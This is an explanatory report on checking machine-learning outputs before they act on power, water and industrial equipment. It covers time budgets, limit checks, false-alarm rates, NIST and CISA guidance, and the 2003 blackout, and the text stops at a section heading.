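# Checking machine-learning outputs before they affect power, water and industrial operations

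## How machine-learning outputs reach physical equipment

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment, such as the pumps of a waterworks, the breakers of a power grid or the valves of a refinery. These systems have used machine learning, in which a program bases its predictions on past data instead of rules written by an engineer, for years, mostly for forecasting and maintenance planning. Some operators now let its outputs change how the equipment runs. A wrong output can then overfill a tank or overload a power line, and a correct one is useless if it arrives too late. Output validation means checking an individual output against physical conditions, limits and the available time before a person or machine acts on it. How much checking is possible depends on how the output reaches the equipment.

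### From sensor to valve

When a pipeline is filling a tank with petrol, a sensor measures the level and sends the reading to a controller, often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that runs stored instructions. The controller compares the reading with a target value, called the setpoint, and sends a command to an actuator, such as a valve, pump, motor or breaker, which physically changes the process. Engineers call this a control loop, and it does not need machine learning. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), the cycle times of control loops range from milliseconds to minutes.

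Supervisory systems oversee the loops. A supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system links a control centre to equipment scattered along a pipeline or across a grid. Its server collects field readings at fixed intervals (NIST gives 5 and 60 seconds as examples) and can send back new setpoints. A distributed control system (DCS) does much the same job within a single site, such as a refinery. Operators follow the process on a set of screens called the human-machine interface, and a database called the historian stores past readings.

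A model that predicts when the tank will be full would usually take its data from the SCADA server or the historian, not the sensor, so the reading is already somewhat old when the calculation starts. Suppose the model predicts that the tank will overflow in 12 minutes. That prediction may go to the operator's screen. The operator decides to stop the filling and selects the valve on the interface, the SCADA server passes the command to the PLC, and the PLC closes the valve. Alternatively, software sends the prediction straight to the PLC, and the valve closes without anyone having looked at the prediction.

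A safety instrumented system may back up both routes. This separate set of sensors, logic and actuators brings the process to a safe state when a limit is reached. It is often independent of the ordinary controls, so a fault in them does not disable it.

### Forecasts, recommendations, setpoints and commands

A machine-learning model monitoring a tank can forecast that the tank will be full in 12 minutes, or recommend that an operator close the inlet valve now. It can also output a setpoint, such as a level of 18 metres, and leave a conventional controller to work out how far to move the valve, within the controller's own limits. Or it can command the valve position directly, in which case those limits may not apply. A wrong forecast can also cause harm by misleading an operator. If the model predicts 40 minutes for a tank that will be full in 12, an operator who trusts it will leave the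 valve open.

In advisory use, the AI recommends and a person decides. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes an example in a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant. One group of participants had an on-screen suggestion box that gave the cause of a predicted failure, even before the alarm, and a short procedure. The other group had to find the alarm and work through the procedure without the suggestion box.

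In closed-loop use, the model's output changes the process without a person approving each action. Control engineers have long used "closed loop" differently, to mean any control by feedback, as NIST does. An ordinary thermostat is closed-loop in that older sense. A model that only advises an operator is therefore still in advisory use, even if the process it advises on is controlled by dozens of these feedback loops.

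A machine-learning model can operate in a closed loop without controlling valves directly. In *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026), language models supervised a simulated chemical plant, the Tennessee Eastman process, which control researchers have used as a test case since the 1990s. The models could adjust nine setpoints within fixed bounds, switch on control loops that engineers had designed beforehand, start one of four prepared procedures, shut the plant down or do nothing. They could not move valves, which conventional controllers did every 36 seconds, while the language model made a decision at most once every 15 minutes.

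Before giving a model either role, engineers can run it against old data. *Online Learning Control Strategies for Industrial Processes* (2025) calls one such arrangement "advisor mode". The controller receives each recorded state of a real production batch and computes the action it would have taken, but the next state again comes from the record. This test cannot show how the plant would have responded to the controller's advice, because the plant never received it.

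### Where these outputs occur in a plant

The Purdue model sorts industrial equipment and networks into levels, from sensors and actuators at level 0 to business systems at levels 4 and 5. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published in December 2025 by nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), matches AI uses to these levels.

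| Purdue level | Equipment | AI uses in the joint guidance | Form of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for training models and spotting deviations | None of its own |
| 1 | PLCs and other local controllers | Small pre-trained models for anomaly detection, load balancing and keeping a known safe state | Classifications, which a controller may act on |
| 2 | SCADA, DCS, operator screens | Early signs of equipment trouble | Alerts to operators |
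| 3 | Site-wide systems, historians | Maintenance prediction, support for operators' decisions | Forecasts and recommendations |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Workflow optimisation, analysis of combined plant and business data | Analyses and plans, often from language models |

According to CISA and its partners, predictive machine-learning models are typically used at levels 0 to 3 and large language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. The individual entries are weaker evidence of what is common, because the agencies present them as a mixture of "established and potential" uses and give no counts. The entries at levels 2 and 3 are alerts, forecasts and recommendations. Only level 1 has entries in which an output might act on equipment directly, and no entry describes a model choosing setpoints.

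That may be changing. Robert Lee, chief executive of the OT-security company Dragos, wrote in *Preparing Critical Infrastructure for the AI Revolution* (2026) that early adopters are moving AI from supporting roles into the control loop. He reports talks and some early deployments in battery, solar and wind farms and in mining. Lee names no sites, and his company sells monitoring for this risk, so the post is better evidence that the shift is happening than of how widespread it is.

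### Sound inputs and plausible outputs

An operator has to establish that the input data are sound, that the output is physically plausible and within every limit, and that a person or system can act on it in time.

The overflow at the Buncefield oil depot in England did not involve AI, but it shows how much depends on input data. *Buncefield*, a report by the COMAH Competent Authority, the British regulator for major accident hazards, describes the sequence of events. At 03:05 on 11 December 2005, the level display for a tank that was filling with petrol froze. The three alarms tied to that gauge could not sound because the displayed level stayed below their thresholds. An independent high-level switch should have stopped the flow, but it was inoperable. Petrol was spilling from the roof vents by 05:37, and the vapour exploded shortly after 06:01, injuring more than 40 people.

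Any forecast computed from that gauge would have wrongly shown that the tank had stopped filling. A range check would have missed the fault because the frozen reading was within the normal range. Comparing the amount of petrol arriving through the pipeline with the change in level would have exposed it, if the control room had the flow figures available. The COMAH Competent Authority found that staff lacked ready information on incoming fuel.

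Alhazmi built such comparisons into the summary of plant conditions given to the language models. One compares the material entering the whole plant with the material leaving it, and others track pairs of readings that should move together. The way the summary presented the data also affected the results. In one scenario, the first version listed the target and measured product compositions as separate numbers, and the main model took no action while the product stayed 13.6 percentage points off target. Once the summary gave the difference between them, the error fell to 0.2 percentage points.

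Similar arithmetic can test the output. If a tank is 20 metres high, holds 10,000 cubic metres and fills at up to 1,200 cubic metres an hour, its level can rise by at most 4 centimetres a minute. A prediction of 10 centimetres a minute must therefore be wrong, and so must a prediction that the level will fall while the inlet is open and the outlet shut. A second, independent sensor helps here as well, and CISA and its partners suggest training staff to check AI outputs that way. But the arithmetic catches only predictions that are physically impossible. The mistaken forecast of 40 minutes instead of 12 would pass, because it corresponds to an inflow of 360 cubic metres an hour, a normal rate for such a tank.

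### The limit check

An operating limit is a physical value that the plant must not exceed, and the obvious check is to compute where an action would take the plant and compare the result with the limit. The trouble is that nobody knows the state of the plant exactly. Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, gives the general form of a check that allows for this. An action is acceptable only if every constraint holds for every plausible state, and not just for the estimated one:

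$$\max_{s \in \mathcal{U}} \; \max_{k} \; c_k(a, s) \le 0$$

Here $a$ is the proposed action and $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of states $s$ consistent with the measurements. Each $c_k$ is a constraint, written to be zero or negative when the action satisfies it. The formula takes the largest value of any constraint in any of these states, and the action may go ahead if that value is zero or negative.

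Suppose the tank's gauge reads 19.52 metres and the proposed action is to keep filling at the full rate for ten minutes, which adds 0.40 metres. The estimated result is 19.92 metres, 8 centimetres below the rim, so a check on the estimate alone would pass the action. If the gauge may be off by 10 centimetres either way, the worst plausible result is 20.02 metres, 2 centimetres above the rim, and a check that accounts for this error rejects the action.

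The review's examples come from robotics, not from plants or grids, and Or is the founder and chief executive of a company, STATE16. In one example, a warehouse robot moves at 1.2 metres a second. With a reaction delay of 0.25 seconds, braking at 1.6 metres per second squared and a margin of 0.2 metres, it needs 0.95 metres to stop. If an obstructed view means the sensors can confirm only 0.8 metres of clearance, the movement should not go ahead, however high the model's confidence. The same mathematics applies to a tank, but the robotics examples are not evidence of how well such checks perform in a plant.

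The check is also reliable only if the set $\mathcal{U}$ contains the true value. At Buncefield, a tolerance of 10 centimetres around the frozen reading would soon have excluded the true level, and the check would have kept approving more petrol. A wider set is more likely to include the true level, but it makes the check reject more actions, possibly all of them. The system then needs a fallback, which may be a conventional controller, a manual procedure or a safe state. In Alhazmi's experiment, a model whose proposal failed the checks had one chance to revise it, after which the system took no action. Taking no action is a poor fallback when a tank is about to overflow. It would also have been a poor one in the simulated plant, where all 15 runs of the five most dangerous scenarios ended in an automatic shutdown when the basic controllers operated alone.

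Even with perfect knowledge of the plant, checking actions one at a time can miss a danger. Alhazmi tested each proposed change of setpoint or control loop by simulating the next six hours with and without it, starting from the exact state of the plant and with the disturbance known. Yet 3 of the 156 runs with language models ended in an automatic shutdown, although every action the system carried out had passed this test. The actions' combined effects had built up in one vessel until its level crossed a limit, between 11 and 22 hours into the run. To catch this, the check on each action would have had to include the earlier actions and look more than six hours ahead. It is also unclear how much the screening contributed, because all 39 runs with the main model still finished without a shutdown when Alhazmi switched it off.

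### The time budget

A correct and permissible output is useless if the response comes too late. The time budget runs from when a condition arises to the last moment a response can still prevent harm, and every step from sensor to actuator uses some of it. In a hypothetical example, a tank will overflow in 12 minutes unless its inlet valve closes.

| Step | Time needed | Clock when the step ends | Clock if the operator investigates for 5 minutes |
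|---|---|---|---|
| Data reach the model | 1 min | 1:00 | 1:00 |
| Model computes its output | 5 s | 1:05 | 1:05 |
| Software checks the output | 30 s | 1:35 | 1:35 |
| Operator responds | 6 min | 7:35 | 12:35 |
| Valve closes | 2 min | 9:35 | 14:35 |
| Time left before overflow at 12:00 | | 2 min 25 s | None: 2 min 35 s late |

In the normal case, 2 minutes 25 seconds remain. Suppose instead that the model is right and the screen reads "close the inlet valve", but no reason is attached and the level looks unremarkable. A careful operator spends 5 minutes finding out why. The tank is already overflowing when the operator gives the order, and at 1,200 cubic metres an hour, about 52 cubic metres of petrol escape before the valve has closed.

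Working backwards from the overflow is more useful to the operator. The valve needs 2 minutes to close, so the order must go out by 10:00. The recommendation appears at 1:35, which leaves 8 minutes 25 seconds for the whole human response. An investigation may use the spare 2 minutes 25 seconds, after which the operator has to close the valve without an explanation. If the display still reads "12 minutes to overflow" when the recommendation appears, it overstates the time left by 1 minute 35 seconds.

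The illustration assumes that the operator takes six minutes, and the result is sensitive to that figure. The UK Process Safety Leadership Group's final report, *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, divides the response to an alarm into observing, diagnosing, planning and acting, all of which must finish before the process passes the point of no return. One of its worked examples allows 5 minutes from an operator alarm to the complete stop of the flow. Another, at a company that had timed its own emergency exercises, allows a deliberately cautious 10 minutes. Replacing the illustration's 8 minutes for operator and valve with these figures leaves 5 minutes 25 seconds in the first case and 25 seconds in the second. The group also advises planners to assume that an ordinary alarm with a human response fails at least one time in ten, and more often under time pressure.

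Removing the operator cuts the total to 3 minutes 35 seconds, which is much of the appeal of closed-loop use, but it also removes the one person who might have noticed a stuck gauge. A compromise is to let the operator investigate and have an independent system close the valve at 10:00 if the operator hasn't acted by then.

Timing estimates for the computing steps should use the worst case, not the average. The response time of a language model in a remote data centre varies from one request to the next, which is one reason *Closed-Loop Control with Rule-Aligned Small Language Models and Multi-Agent Self-Correction* (2026) uses a compact model. Alhazmi's simulation avoided this variation by fixing the delay at three minutes for every decision, however long the model took. Three minutes is short for a plant that drifts towards a limit over hours. In the tank illustration, which allows the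 model 5 seconds, a three-minute delay would use up the whole margin and make the valve 30 seconds late.

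## What security controls on AI components leave unchecked

Much of the official guidance on AI in industry concerns component controls, the safeguards on the AI system itself. They restrict who may use a model and which version runs, and they check whether anyone has tampered with its data. Operators need them because an attacker who can alter a model can alter every prediction it makes. But a model can also be wrong when nobody has tampered with it, so a machine can break down even when all these safeguards work as intended.

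### NIST's control overlays

In January, NIST (2026) released an annotated outline of a document, called an overlay, that will apply its catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, to predictive AI. The catalogue covers information systems of every kind, and NIST publishes standard selections from it, called baselines. An overlay adapts a baseline to one situation. It can add controls, fill in values that the catalogue leaves open, or explain how a control applies in that situation.

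The outline's two use cases are screening job applicants and predictive maintenance. In the second, a model reads sensor data, predicts equipment failures and automates the work orders. The organisation later updates the model based on the maintenance the equipment actually needed.

NIST chooses the controls by starting from its own list of known attacks on machine learning and looking for controls that counter them. Each of the 11 controls with finished text lists the reference number of at least one attack. Model errors that no attack caused have no such number, so NIST has little reason under this procedure to select controls against them.

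The January outline is still the newest text. NIST had planned to issue drafts of an overview volume, NISTIR 8605, and of the predictive-AI overlay, NISTIR 8605A, by the end of June 2026. As of its update on 20 October, NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, offered only the outline and a concept paper from August 2025. (The new name follows an executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage.) The outline lists 48 more controls that NIST may include, so the final overlay could look quite different.

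NIST's Cyber AI Profile, which applies the agency's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI, also focuses on security. According to Inside Privacy's *NIST publishes preliminary draft of cybersecurity framework profile for artificial intelligence*, the draft covers securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence and defending against attackers who use AI.

### A wrong prediction from an untouched model

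Suppose a cooling-water pump has always run at one speed, and a model has been trained to predict bearing failure from the pump's vibration readings. The plant then fits a variable-speed drive and runs the pump more slowly. The pump now vibrates less, so a worn bearing produces the same readings that a healthy one produced at full speed. When the bearing starts to wear, the model predicts no failure within 30 days.

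| Control | What it establishes | What it finds in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege (AC-6) | People and programs have only the access they need | Nothing: all access was authorised |
| Baseline configuration (CM-2) | The software, model and data pipeline match an approved record | Nothing: they match |
| Impact analysis (CM-4) | Someone has assessed how a change may affect the model | Nothing, unless the analysis includes changes to the pump |
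| Input validation (SI-10) | Data arrive in an accepted form from an accepted source | Nothing: the readings are genuine |
| Output filtering (SI-15) | The output has the expected content | Nothing, unless the operator defines "expected" by the pump's condition |
| Fail-safe procedures (SI-17) | A prepared response follows each listed failure | Nothing, unless the list includes a doubtful prediction |

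As NIST words them, none of the six controls compares the prediction with the bearing's actual condition. Impact analysis comes closest. NIST warns that minor configuration changes can make a predictive model less accurate, and wants organisations to analyse how such changes affect the model's behaviour. But the analysis covers the AI system's infrastructure, software and data pipeline, and the change here was to the pump. The engineers who approved the new drive could have caught the problem by asking which models depended on the pump's speed.

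The outline has no tailored text for input validation yet. One enhancement it lists would restrict inputs to trusted sources and approved formats. The vibration sensor's readings meet both conditions and are accurate, but the model is missing the pump's speed.

NIST designed output filtering for a different problem from output validation. myctrl.tools' *SI-15 Information Output Filtering*, a third-party copy of the catalogue entry, requires output to be "consistent with the expected content". Its example is SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into an input field and the program returns data that it should have withheld. A filter against this looks for content that does not belong, so it would pass a maintenance model's "No failure expected within 30 days" even when the prediction is wrong, because the model normally produces output like that.

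The operator lists the failures that fail-safe procedures cover and the response to each. myctrl.tools' *SI-17 Fail-Safe Procedures* gives lost communications as an example of a failure, and responses range from doing nothing to shutting down a process. In the pump example, all the equipment is communicating normally.

Two other controls do concern the model's performance. One sets quality metrics that a model must meet before deployment, although NIST describes these as benchmarks for resilience against known types of attack. The other monitors the model in real time and flags responses outside established parameters, because they may mean an attacker is probing it. The pump's model would pass this check too, since its response was ordinary.

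### Why most alarms can be false

False alarms are less dramatic than missed failures but usually far more numerous, because most machines are healthy most of the time. Suppose 100 machines run for ten months, or 1,000 machine-months, and 2 failures occur. A model detects 90% of coming failures (its sensitivity) and raises a false alarm in 2% of the machine-months without one. On average, it gives 1.8 true alarms and about 20 false ones, so about 1 alarm in 12 is real.

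In general, if $p$ is the share of machine-months with a failure, $s$ the sensitivity and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f\,(1-p)} = \frac{0.9 \times 0.002}{0.9 \times 0.002 + 0.02 \times 0.998} \approx 0.083$$

The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on the base rate $p$, a property of the machines, not the model. On an older fleet with 20 failures in 1,000 machine-months, nearly half of the same model's alarms would be real. A vendor might test the model on 100 machine-months with failures and 100 without, and truthfully report that 98% of its alarms were correct. The buyer with 2 failures in 1,000 machine-months would still get 11 false alarms for every real one.

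Overall accuracy doesn't help in judging the model either. It is right in 98.0% of the 1,000 machine-months, but a program that never raised an alarm would be right in 99.8%.

An alarm is actionable if it justifies the response, which depends on both the share of alarms that are real and the work and downtime the response requires. If each alarm leads to a three-hour inspection, technicians spend about 65 hours per 1,000 machine-months, or 36 hours for each real fault. That may be worthwhile for a large generator. If technicians instead replace the bearing after each alarm, which stops the machine for 12 hours, the 22 or so alarms cause 261 hours of downtime to prevent 1.8 failures. Replacement then reduces total downtime only if an unplanned failure would stop the machine for more than 145 hours, or about six days. The same prediction can therefore be reliable enough to justify an inspection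 but far too unreliable to justify a replacement. This difference matters more when work orders are automated, because the first person to judge the alarm may be the technician who has come to take the machine apart.

For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to 0.18%, with no loss of sensitivity. Adding a second measurement may be easier. Suppose a technician with a handheld vibration meter can dismiss 95% of the false alarms and confirm 90% of the true ones. For every 1,000 machine-months, about 1 false alarm and 1.6 true ones then remain, so around 62% of the remaining alarms are real, but the two steps together miss 0.38 failures instead of 0.2. The calculation assumes that the two measurements err independently. If both react to the same harmless change in load, the meter will confirm many of the false alarms.

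The false alarms can also damage the model later, because the organisation in NIST's use case retrains it on the maintenance that turned out to be necessary. A technician who replaces a sound bearing may close the work order as "bearing replaced", and the software may count this as a correctly predicted failure. In the worst case, about 20 false examples enter the training data with every 2 real failures. The retraining looks normal to a security team because an authorised program has read authorised records.

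### Whose job the output check is

It may seem unfair to fault the overlays for omitting maintenance guidance, since they are security documents. According to NIST's project page, they are meant to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and users. NIST wants organisations to use them alongside their existing risk programme and adopt as many or as few of the suggestions as they like. A plant with competent reliability engineers presumably tests its maintenance models anyway, and a single overlay that tried to specify such tests for pumps, transformers and recruitment software would probably be useless for all of them.

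The listed controls also allow output checks. An operator could define a prediction's "expected content" as agreement with the latest temperature reading and with the vibration expected at the current speed. The list of failures could include a prediction that disagrees with either value, with an inspection as the response. Quality metrics could include the share of alarms that technicians confirm on the operator's own machines.

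I would accept most of this defence if the outline made clear who is responsible for what. But NIST assumes that the organisation already has a process for managing cybersecurity risk and controls for its other systems. The outline does not state that someone else has to check whether the predictions are right. A utility could adopt every control, pass an audit of them and reasonably believe that it had dealt with the risks of its maintenance model.

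### The joint guidance of December 2025

CISA and its partners go considerably further in their guidance specifically on AI in OT. They call on operators to know how many false positives and false negatives to expect, and how the false positives compare with the base rate of true positives.

It also works through the example of a fictional generator for which a model should predict failures 30 days ahead. The project has to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, and its data may use at most 80% of the network's bandwidth. Erroneous alarms must be "rare" and come with context, so that operators can act on them and do not become fatigued. The agencies don't define "rare" with a number, although this requirement needs one most. Even with a false-alarm rate of 2%, 11 out of 12 alarms can be false. The only risk included in the example is that the company replaces equipment too early.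 The example leaves out the risk that the generator fails without warning, which the project is meant to prevent.

CISA and its partners suggest monitoring a maintenance model with a statistical test that detects outliers in its predictions. The test would catch a sudden prediction that every machine will fail next week, but it would miss the pump model's wrong prediction, which was unremarkable. It may also flag a correct warning, because real failures are unusual.

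Several other recommendations would bring in evidence from outside the model:

- **Alternative sensors.** The independent check on an output can also come from the human senses: a technician who puts a hand on the pump may feel that the bearing is hot. Staff should know what to do when an output is invalid.
- **Human intervention points.** Where AI changes control logic, a safety threshold, a reading from another sensor or a change in the plant's state should bring in a person. The agencies warn that problems with such systems can escalate before operators notice.
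- **Thresholds for reverting.** Operators should decide in advance when poor outputs will return the process to a non-AI system.
- **Staged testing.** Tests begin on simple test equipment and move to more realistic systems, including hardware in the loop, where real control equipment runs against a simulated machine. Only then does the AI enter production, for further testing.

The agencies say that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because they can fabricate plausible but false information. The guidance cites no experiment to support this judgement. Alhazmi's simulation offers some evidence against it, though the automatic shutdown system remained in place in that simulation.

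CISA and its partners define safety as physical safety, so the warning clearly doesn't cover a language model that drafts work orders for office air conditioning. It is less clear whether the warning covers a model that recommends postponing the repair of a pressure-relief valve. That is nominally a maintenance decision, but a wrong recommendation could burst a vessel.

The guidance imposes no requirements, as its disclaimer states, and it leaves the threshold values and detailed test methods to the operator. That is reasonable, because no single threshold would suit both a generator and a chlorine pump. But choosing a threshold is harder than the guidance makes it sound. For example, an operator might decide to return to fixed-interval maintenance after 20 false alarms in a row. If 1 alarm in 12 is real, a model that performs exactly as specified still has an 18% chance that its next 20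 alarms are all false.

Testing has the same difficulty with rare events. At 2 failures per 1,000 machine-months, an operator needs 10,000 machine-months to see 20 failures, which takes 100 machines more than eight years. If the model detects 18 of the 20, its measured sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. Hardware-in-the-loop testing can supply more failures, as long as the simulated bearing fails the way real ones do.

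The agencies acknowledge that current international AI standards mainly suit ordinary IT environments and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards of critical infrastructure. Yet the three technical documents they recommend, all from the European standards body ETSI, deal with cybersecurity and the security of the data supply chain.

### Model updates that change no recorded configuration

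Even a well-chosen threshold applies only to the model the operator tested, and the vendor may replace that model. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* (September 2026) describes how a replacement can fail to trigger a power company's change process. In North America, the CIP-010 standard requires utilities to keep a baseline configuration of certain grid computer systems and to control changes to it. The baseline includes the operating system, installed software, open network ports and security patches. A vendor's model update can change the recommendation on an operator's screen without changing any of these items.

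Comparing a utility's computers with their baseline can miss a change to a model that runs on the vendor's servers. Suppose the utility's program sends sensor readings to a fixed network address and receives a prediction, and the vendor puts a new model behind that address. Some predictions change for the same readings, but the comparison finds no difference because the program, its version number and the open ports on the utility's computers are the same as before.

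The new model can be better by the vendor's standards and still give the utility more false alarms. Suppose it detects 95% of failures instead of 90%, but its false-alarm rate rises from 2% to 4%. The vendor can fairly advertise that it finds more failures. For every 1,000 machine-months, a utility with 2 failures now gets about 42 alarms instead of 22, and the share that are real falls from 1 in 12 to 1 in 22. If the system issues work orders automatically, their number nearly doubles without anyone at the utility having approved a change.

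Similarly, Ampyx Cyber notes that a vendor may switch on a new feature in a product the utility approved two years earlier, or an employee may connect an approved tool to a new data source. The company is a consultancy in this field, and the incidents it describes occurred outside the utility sector, so its article explains how the gap can arise but is not evidence that the gap has caused trouble on a grid.

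NIST's outline would help in some of these cases. NIST wants the baseline to include the model's architecture, configuration and data pipeline. A utility that stores the model on its own computers can see when the file changes, but one that uses a hosted model depends on the vendor to announce updates. CISA and its partners therefore recommend contracts that spell out a product's AI features and let the operator disable some of them. They also want vendors to disclose any sign that the AI can give improper advice, but a vendor may not consider an update improper if it causes more false alarms while missing fewer failures.

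A utility can also look for changes itself by running a fixed set of old sensor readings through the model every week. If the model always gives the same output for the same input, any difference means that something has changed. Language models often include deliberate randomness, so the utility would have to compare many runs. The test detects a change quickly, but it cannot easily show which version is better. The stored readings would have to include many real failures to show that, and the utility may have recorded only a handful.

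### What NIST's next profile would add

NIST has begun work on guidance that comes closer to output validation. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a two-page concept note from April, proposes applying NIST's general AI Risk Management Framework to critical infrastructure, including operational technology (OT). The profile would help operators tell developers and suppliers what they require of an AI system.

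The note refers to plant-monitoring systems that watch for changes "outside verified regions of validity". In the pump example, if engineers had tested the model only between 1,400 and 1,500 revolutions a minute, a separate check on the pump's speed would withhold or flag the model's predictions at 1,100. The check would not need any information about bearings. It would not help with the 20 false alarms, though, because a model can raise false alarms well inside the range that its engineers tested.

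Sheh and Stanley also list deterministic behaviour, fail-safe operation and graceful degradation, meaning that a system loses performance gradually and alerts its supervisors instead of failing all at once. Deterministic behaviour would make the weekly test with old readings straightforward, but a deterministic model can be wrong in the same way every time. The promise to support rigorous testing, evaluation, validation and verification with practical and measurable steps may be the most useful, but it is also the vaguest. Sheh and Stanley do not specify how many failures a test should include or what false-alarm rate is acceptable.

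NIST does not appear to have published a draft of its *AI RMF Profile on Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure*. In June 2026 the project's web page still presented the concept note, in which NIST was asking operators for use cases and for gaps in existing guidance.

### New York's inquiry

There is little public evidence of how utilities oversee their AI in practice, but New York's Public Service Commission has started to collect some. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (Walton, 2026), included in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, reports that the commission opened an inquiry on 17 September 2026 and gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to file an inventory of every use of AI in their operations. Walton calls this an audit, but it has not yet produced findings about actual oversight. The inventories were due by 16 November, and no assessment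 of them seems to be public so far.

The utilities also have to disclose their policies, procedures and protocols for AI. According to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026), they must report twice a year and state whether each system uses classical machine learning or generative AI. The uses known so far include equipment inspection, outage prediction and customer service. Regulators are looking beyond security, since their listed concerns include "functional brittleness" and misconfiguration as well as cyberattacks and privacy.

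In its inquiry, the commission plans to judge the procedures against "commonly accepted AI Governance frameworks", Utility Dive reports. A utility could do well on that measure with a complete inventory, strict access rules and a signed policy on human review. To learn whether the human review of model outputs works, the commission would also need to ask how many of the model's alarms technicians investigated, how many were real and which failures occurred without an alarm. The press accounts of the order don't mention these figures.

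## The 2003 blackout and the checks now required in grid control rooms

North American grid operators are already bound by rules on the quality and timing of the software analysis they use. Several of these rules stem from the blackout of 14 August 2003, which cut power to an estimated 50 million people in the United States and Ontario. The software involved was conventional, with no machine learning, and operators kept relying on it after some of its outputs had stopped and others had gone out of date.

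### The afternoon of 14 August 2003

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces the blackout to northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron. FirstEnergy's reliability coordinator, which watches a wider region and warns the utilities in it of trouble, was the Midwest ISO (MISO).

MISO's main tool was a state estimator, which turns scattered measurements into one consistent picture of the grid. At about 12:15 its result disagreed badly with the measurements, because the software still listed a failed line as in service. An analyst stopped the estimator from running automatically every five minutes, corrected the error and had good results by 13:07. He then forgot to switch the automatic runs back on and went to lunch. MISO discovered this at about 14:40, but the estimator failed again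 because another line had gone out at 14:02 and the software still listed it as in service.

FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled shortly after 14:14, and nothing was set up to warn anyone that it had failed. The stalled program then moved to a backup server, which crashed as well. The IT staff restarted the main server at 15:08. The alarms still did not work, but the staff did not check this with the control room.

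| Time | On the grid | In the control rooms |
|---|---|---|
| 13:31 | Eastlake 5, a 597 MW generating unit, shuts down | FirstEnergy does not study what a further loss would do |
| 14:27 | The Star–South Canton line touches a tree, trips and reconnects | A neighbouring utility, AEP, phones about it; FirstEnergy has no alarm |
| 15:05 | The Harding–Chamberlin line fails at 44% of its rating | FirstEnergy and MISO both miss it |
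| 15:32 | The Hanna–Juniper line fails at 88% of its rating | At 15:36 MISO phones to warn what would happen if this line failed |
| 15:41 | Star–South Canton fails at 93% of its emergency rating | At 15:42 a FirstEnergy operator tells IT that the computers are not updating |
| 16:05 | The Sammis–Star line fails, after many smaller lines | MISO's tools have been fully back for about two minutes |
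| 16:10 | The north-eastern grid breaks into separate islands | |

FirstEnergy's computers were still collecting valid measurements, and MISO and AEP were receiving them. An operator who knew the alarms had failed could have checked the screens by hand. Instead, the operators took the lack of alarms as evidence that the grid was fine. When AEP phoned again at 15:19 to confirm the 14:27 trip, the FirstEnergy operator replied that there was no problem because there had been no alarms. Some paper charts in the control room also showed flat lines because their pens kept drawing the last valid value, but apparently nobody noticed.

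The software failures were only part of the cause. The three main lines all hit overgrown trees while carrying less than their emergency ratings, so comparing flows with ratings would not have predicted the first failure. Working tools would have shown how vulnerable the grid was after that failure. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, cutting off 500 MW of customers around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41 might not have saved Star–South Canton, but it would have kept Sammis–Star, the line whose loss began the wider cascade, in service.

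Better information would have helped only if operators could also act on it in time. AEP could see the overload on Star–South Canton and at 15:35 asked PJM, the coordinator for its area, to arrange 350 MW of relief by cutting scheduled power transfers. Most such requests were for 25 to 50 MW, so the operators stopped to confirm why this one was so large. The line failed less than seven minutes after the request. Such cuts usually took effect 30 to 60 minutes after the order, and later analysis found that this one would hardly have reduced the overload.

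### How a state estimator finds a bad measurement

The laws of electric circuits tie the readings on a grid together. Power flowing into a substation has to flow out again, for example, so a set of readings that breaks this balance must contain an error. A state estimator searches for the voltages $x$ across the grid that best fit all the readings at once:

$$\min_x \; J(x) = \sum_i \frac{\left(z_i - h_i(x)\right)^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

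Here $z_i$ is a reading, $h_i(x)$ is the value that the network equations give for it, and $\sigma_i$ is the meter's usual error, so accurate meters count for more. NERC's *Real-time Assessment Quality of Analysis* (2019) describes this method, weighted least squares, as the typical one. (NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes the grid's reliability standards.)

Suppose a substation has one incoming line, where the meter reads 100 MW, and two outgoing lines, A and B. The meter on A reads 60 MW. The meters at the two ends of B read 70 and 40 MW, although the line loses almost no power. Each meter is usually right to within about 2 MW. The best fit is 106 MW coming in, 54 on A and 52 on B, which differs from the four readings by 6, 6, 18 and 12 MW. Dividing each difference by 2 MW, squaring the results and adding them gives $J = 135$. With four sound meters, $J$ would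 exceed 9.2 only one time in a hundred, so at least one reading is bad.

The 70 MW reading is furthest from the fit, even after the usual correction for how far each reading is expected to stray. If that reading is removed, the other three agree exactly, since 60 and 40 add up to 100.

This works only because the meters overlap. If B had only the meter reading 70 MW, the readings would still be 30 MW out of balance, but the fit would spread the error evenly, so all three meters would look equally suspect. The fit cannot check a quantity that only one meter measures and that no equation ties to other readings.

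The equations also depend on which lines are in service. If that list is wrong, accurate readings look bad, as happened at MISO. The estimator's internal check worked there, showing that the model and the measurements did not describe the same grid. But MISO had no quick way to find the wrong entry and no other method to use in the meantime. Its "flowgate" tool, which monitors selected groups of lines, was more misleading because after 15:05 it kept producing results as if the Harding–Chamberlin line were still in service.

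### Surviving the loss of any one element

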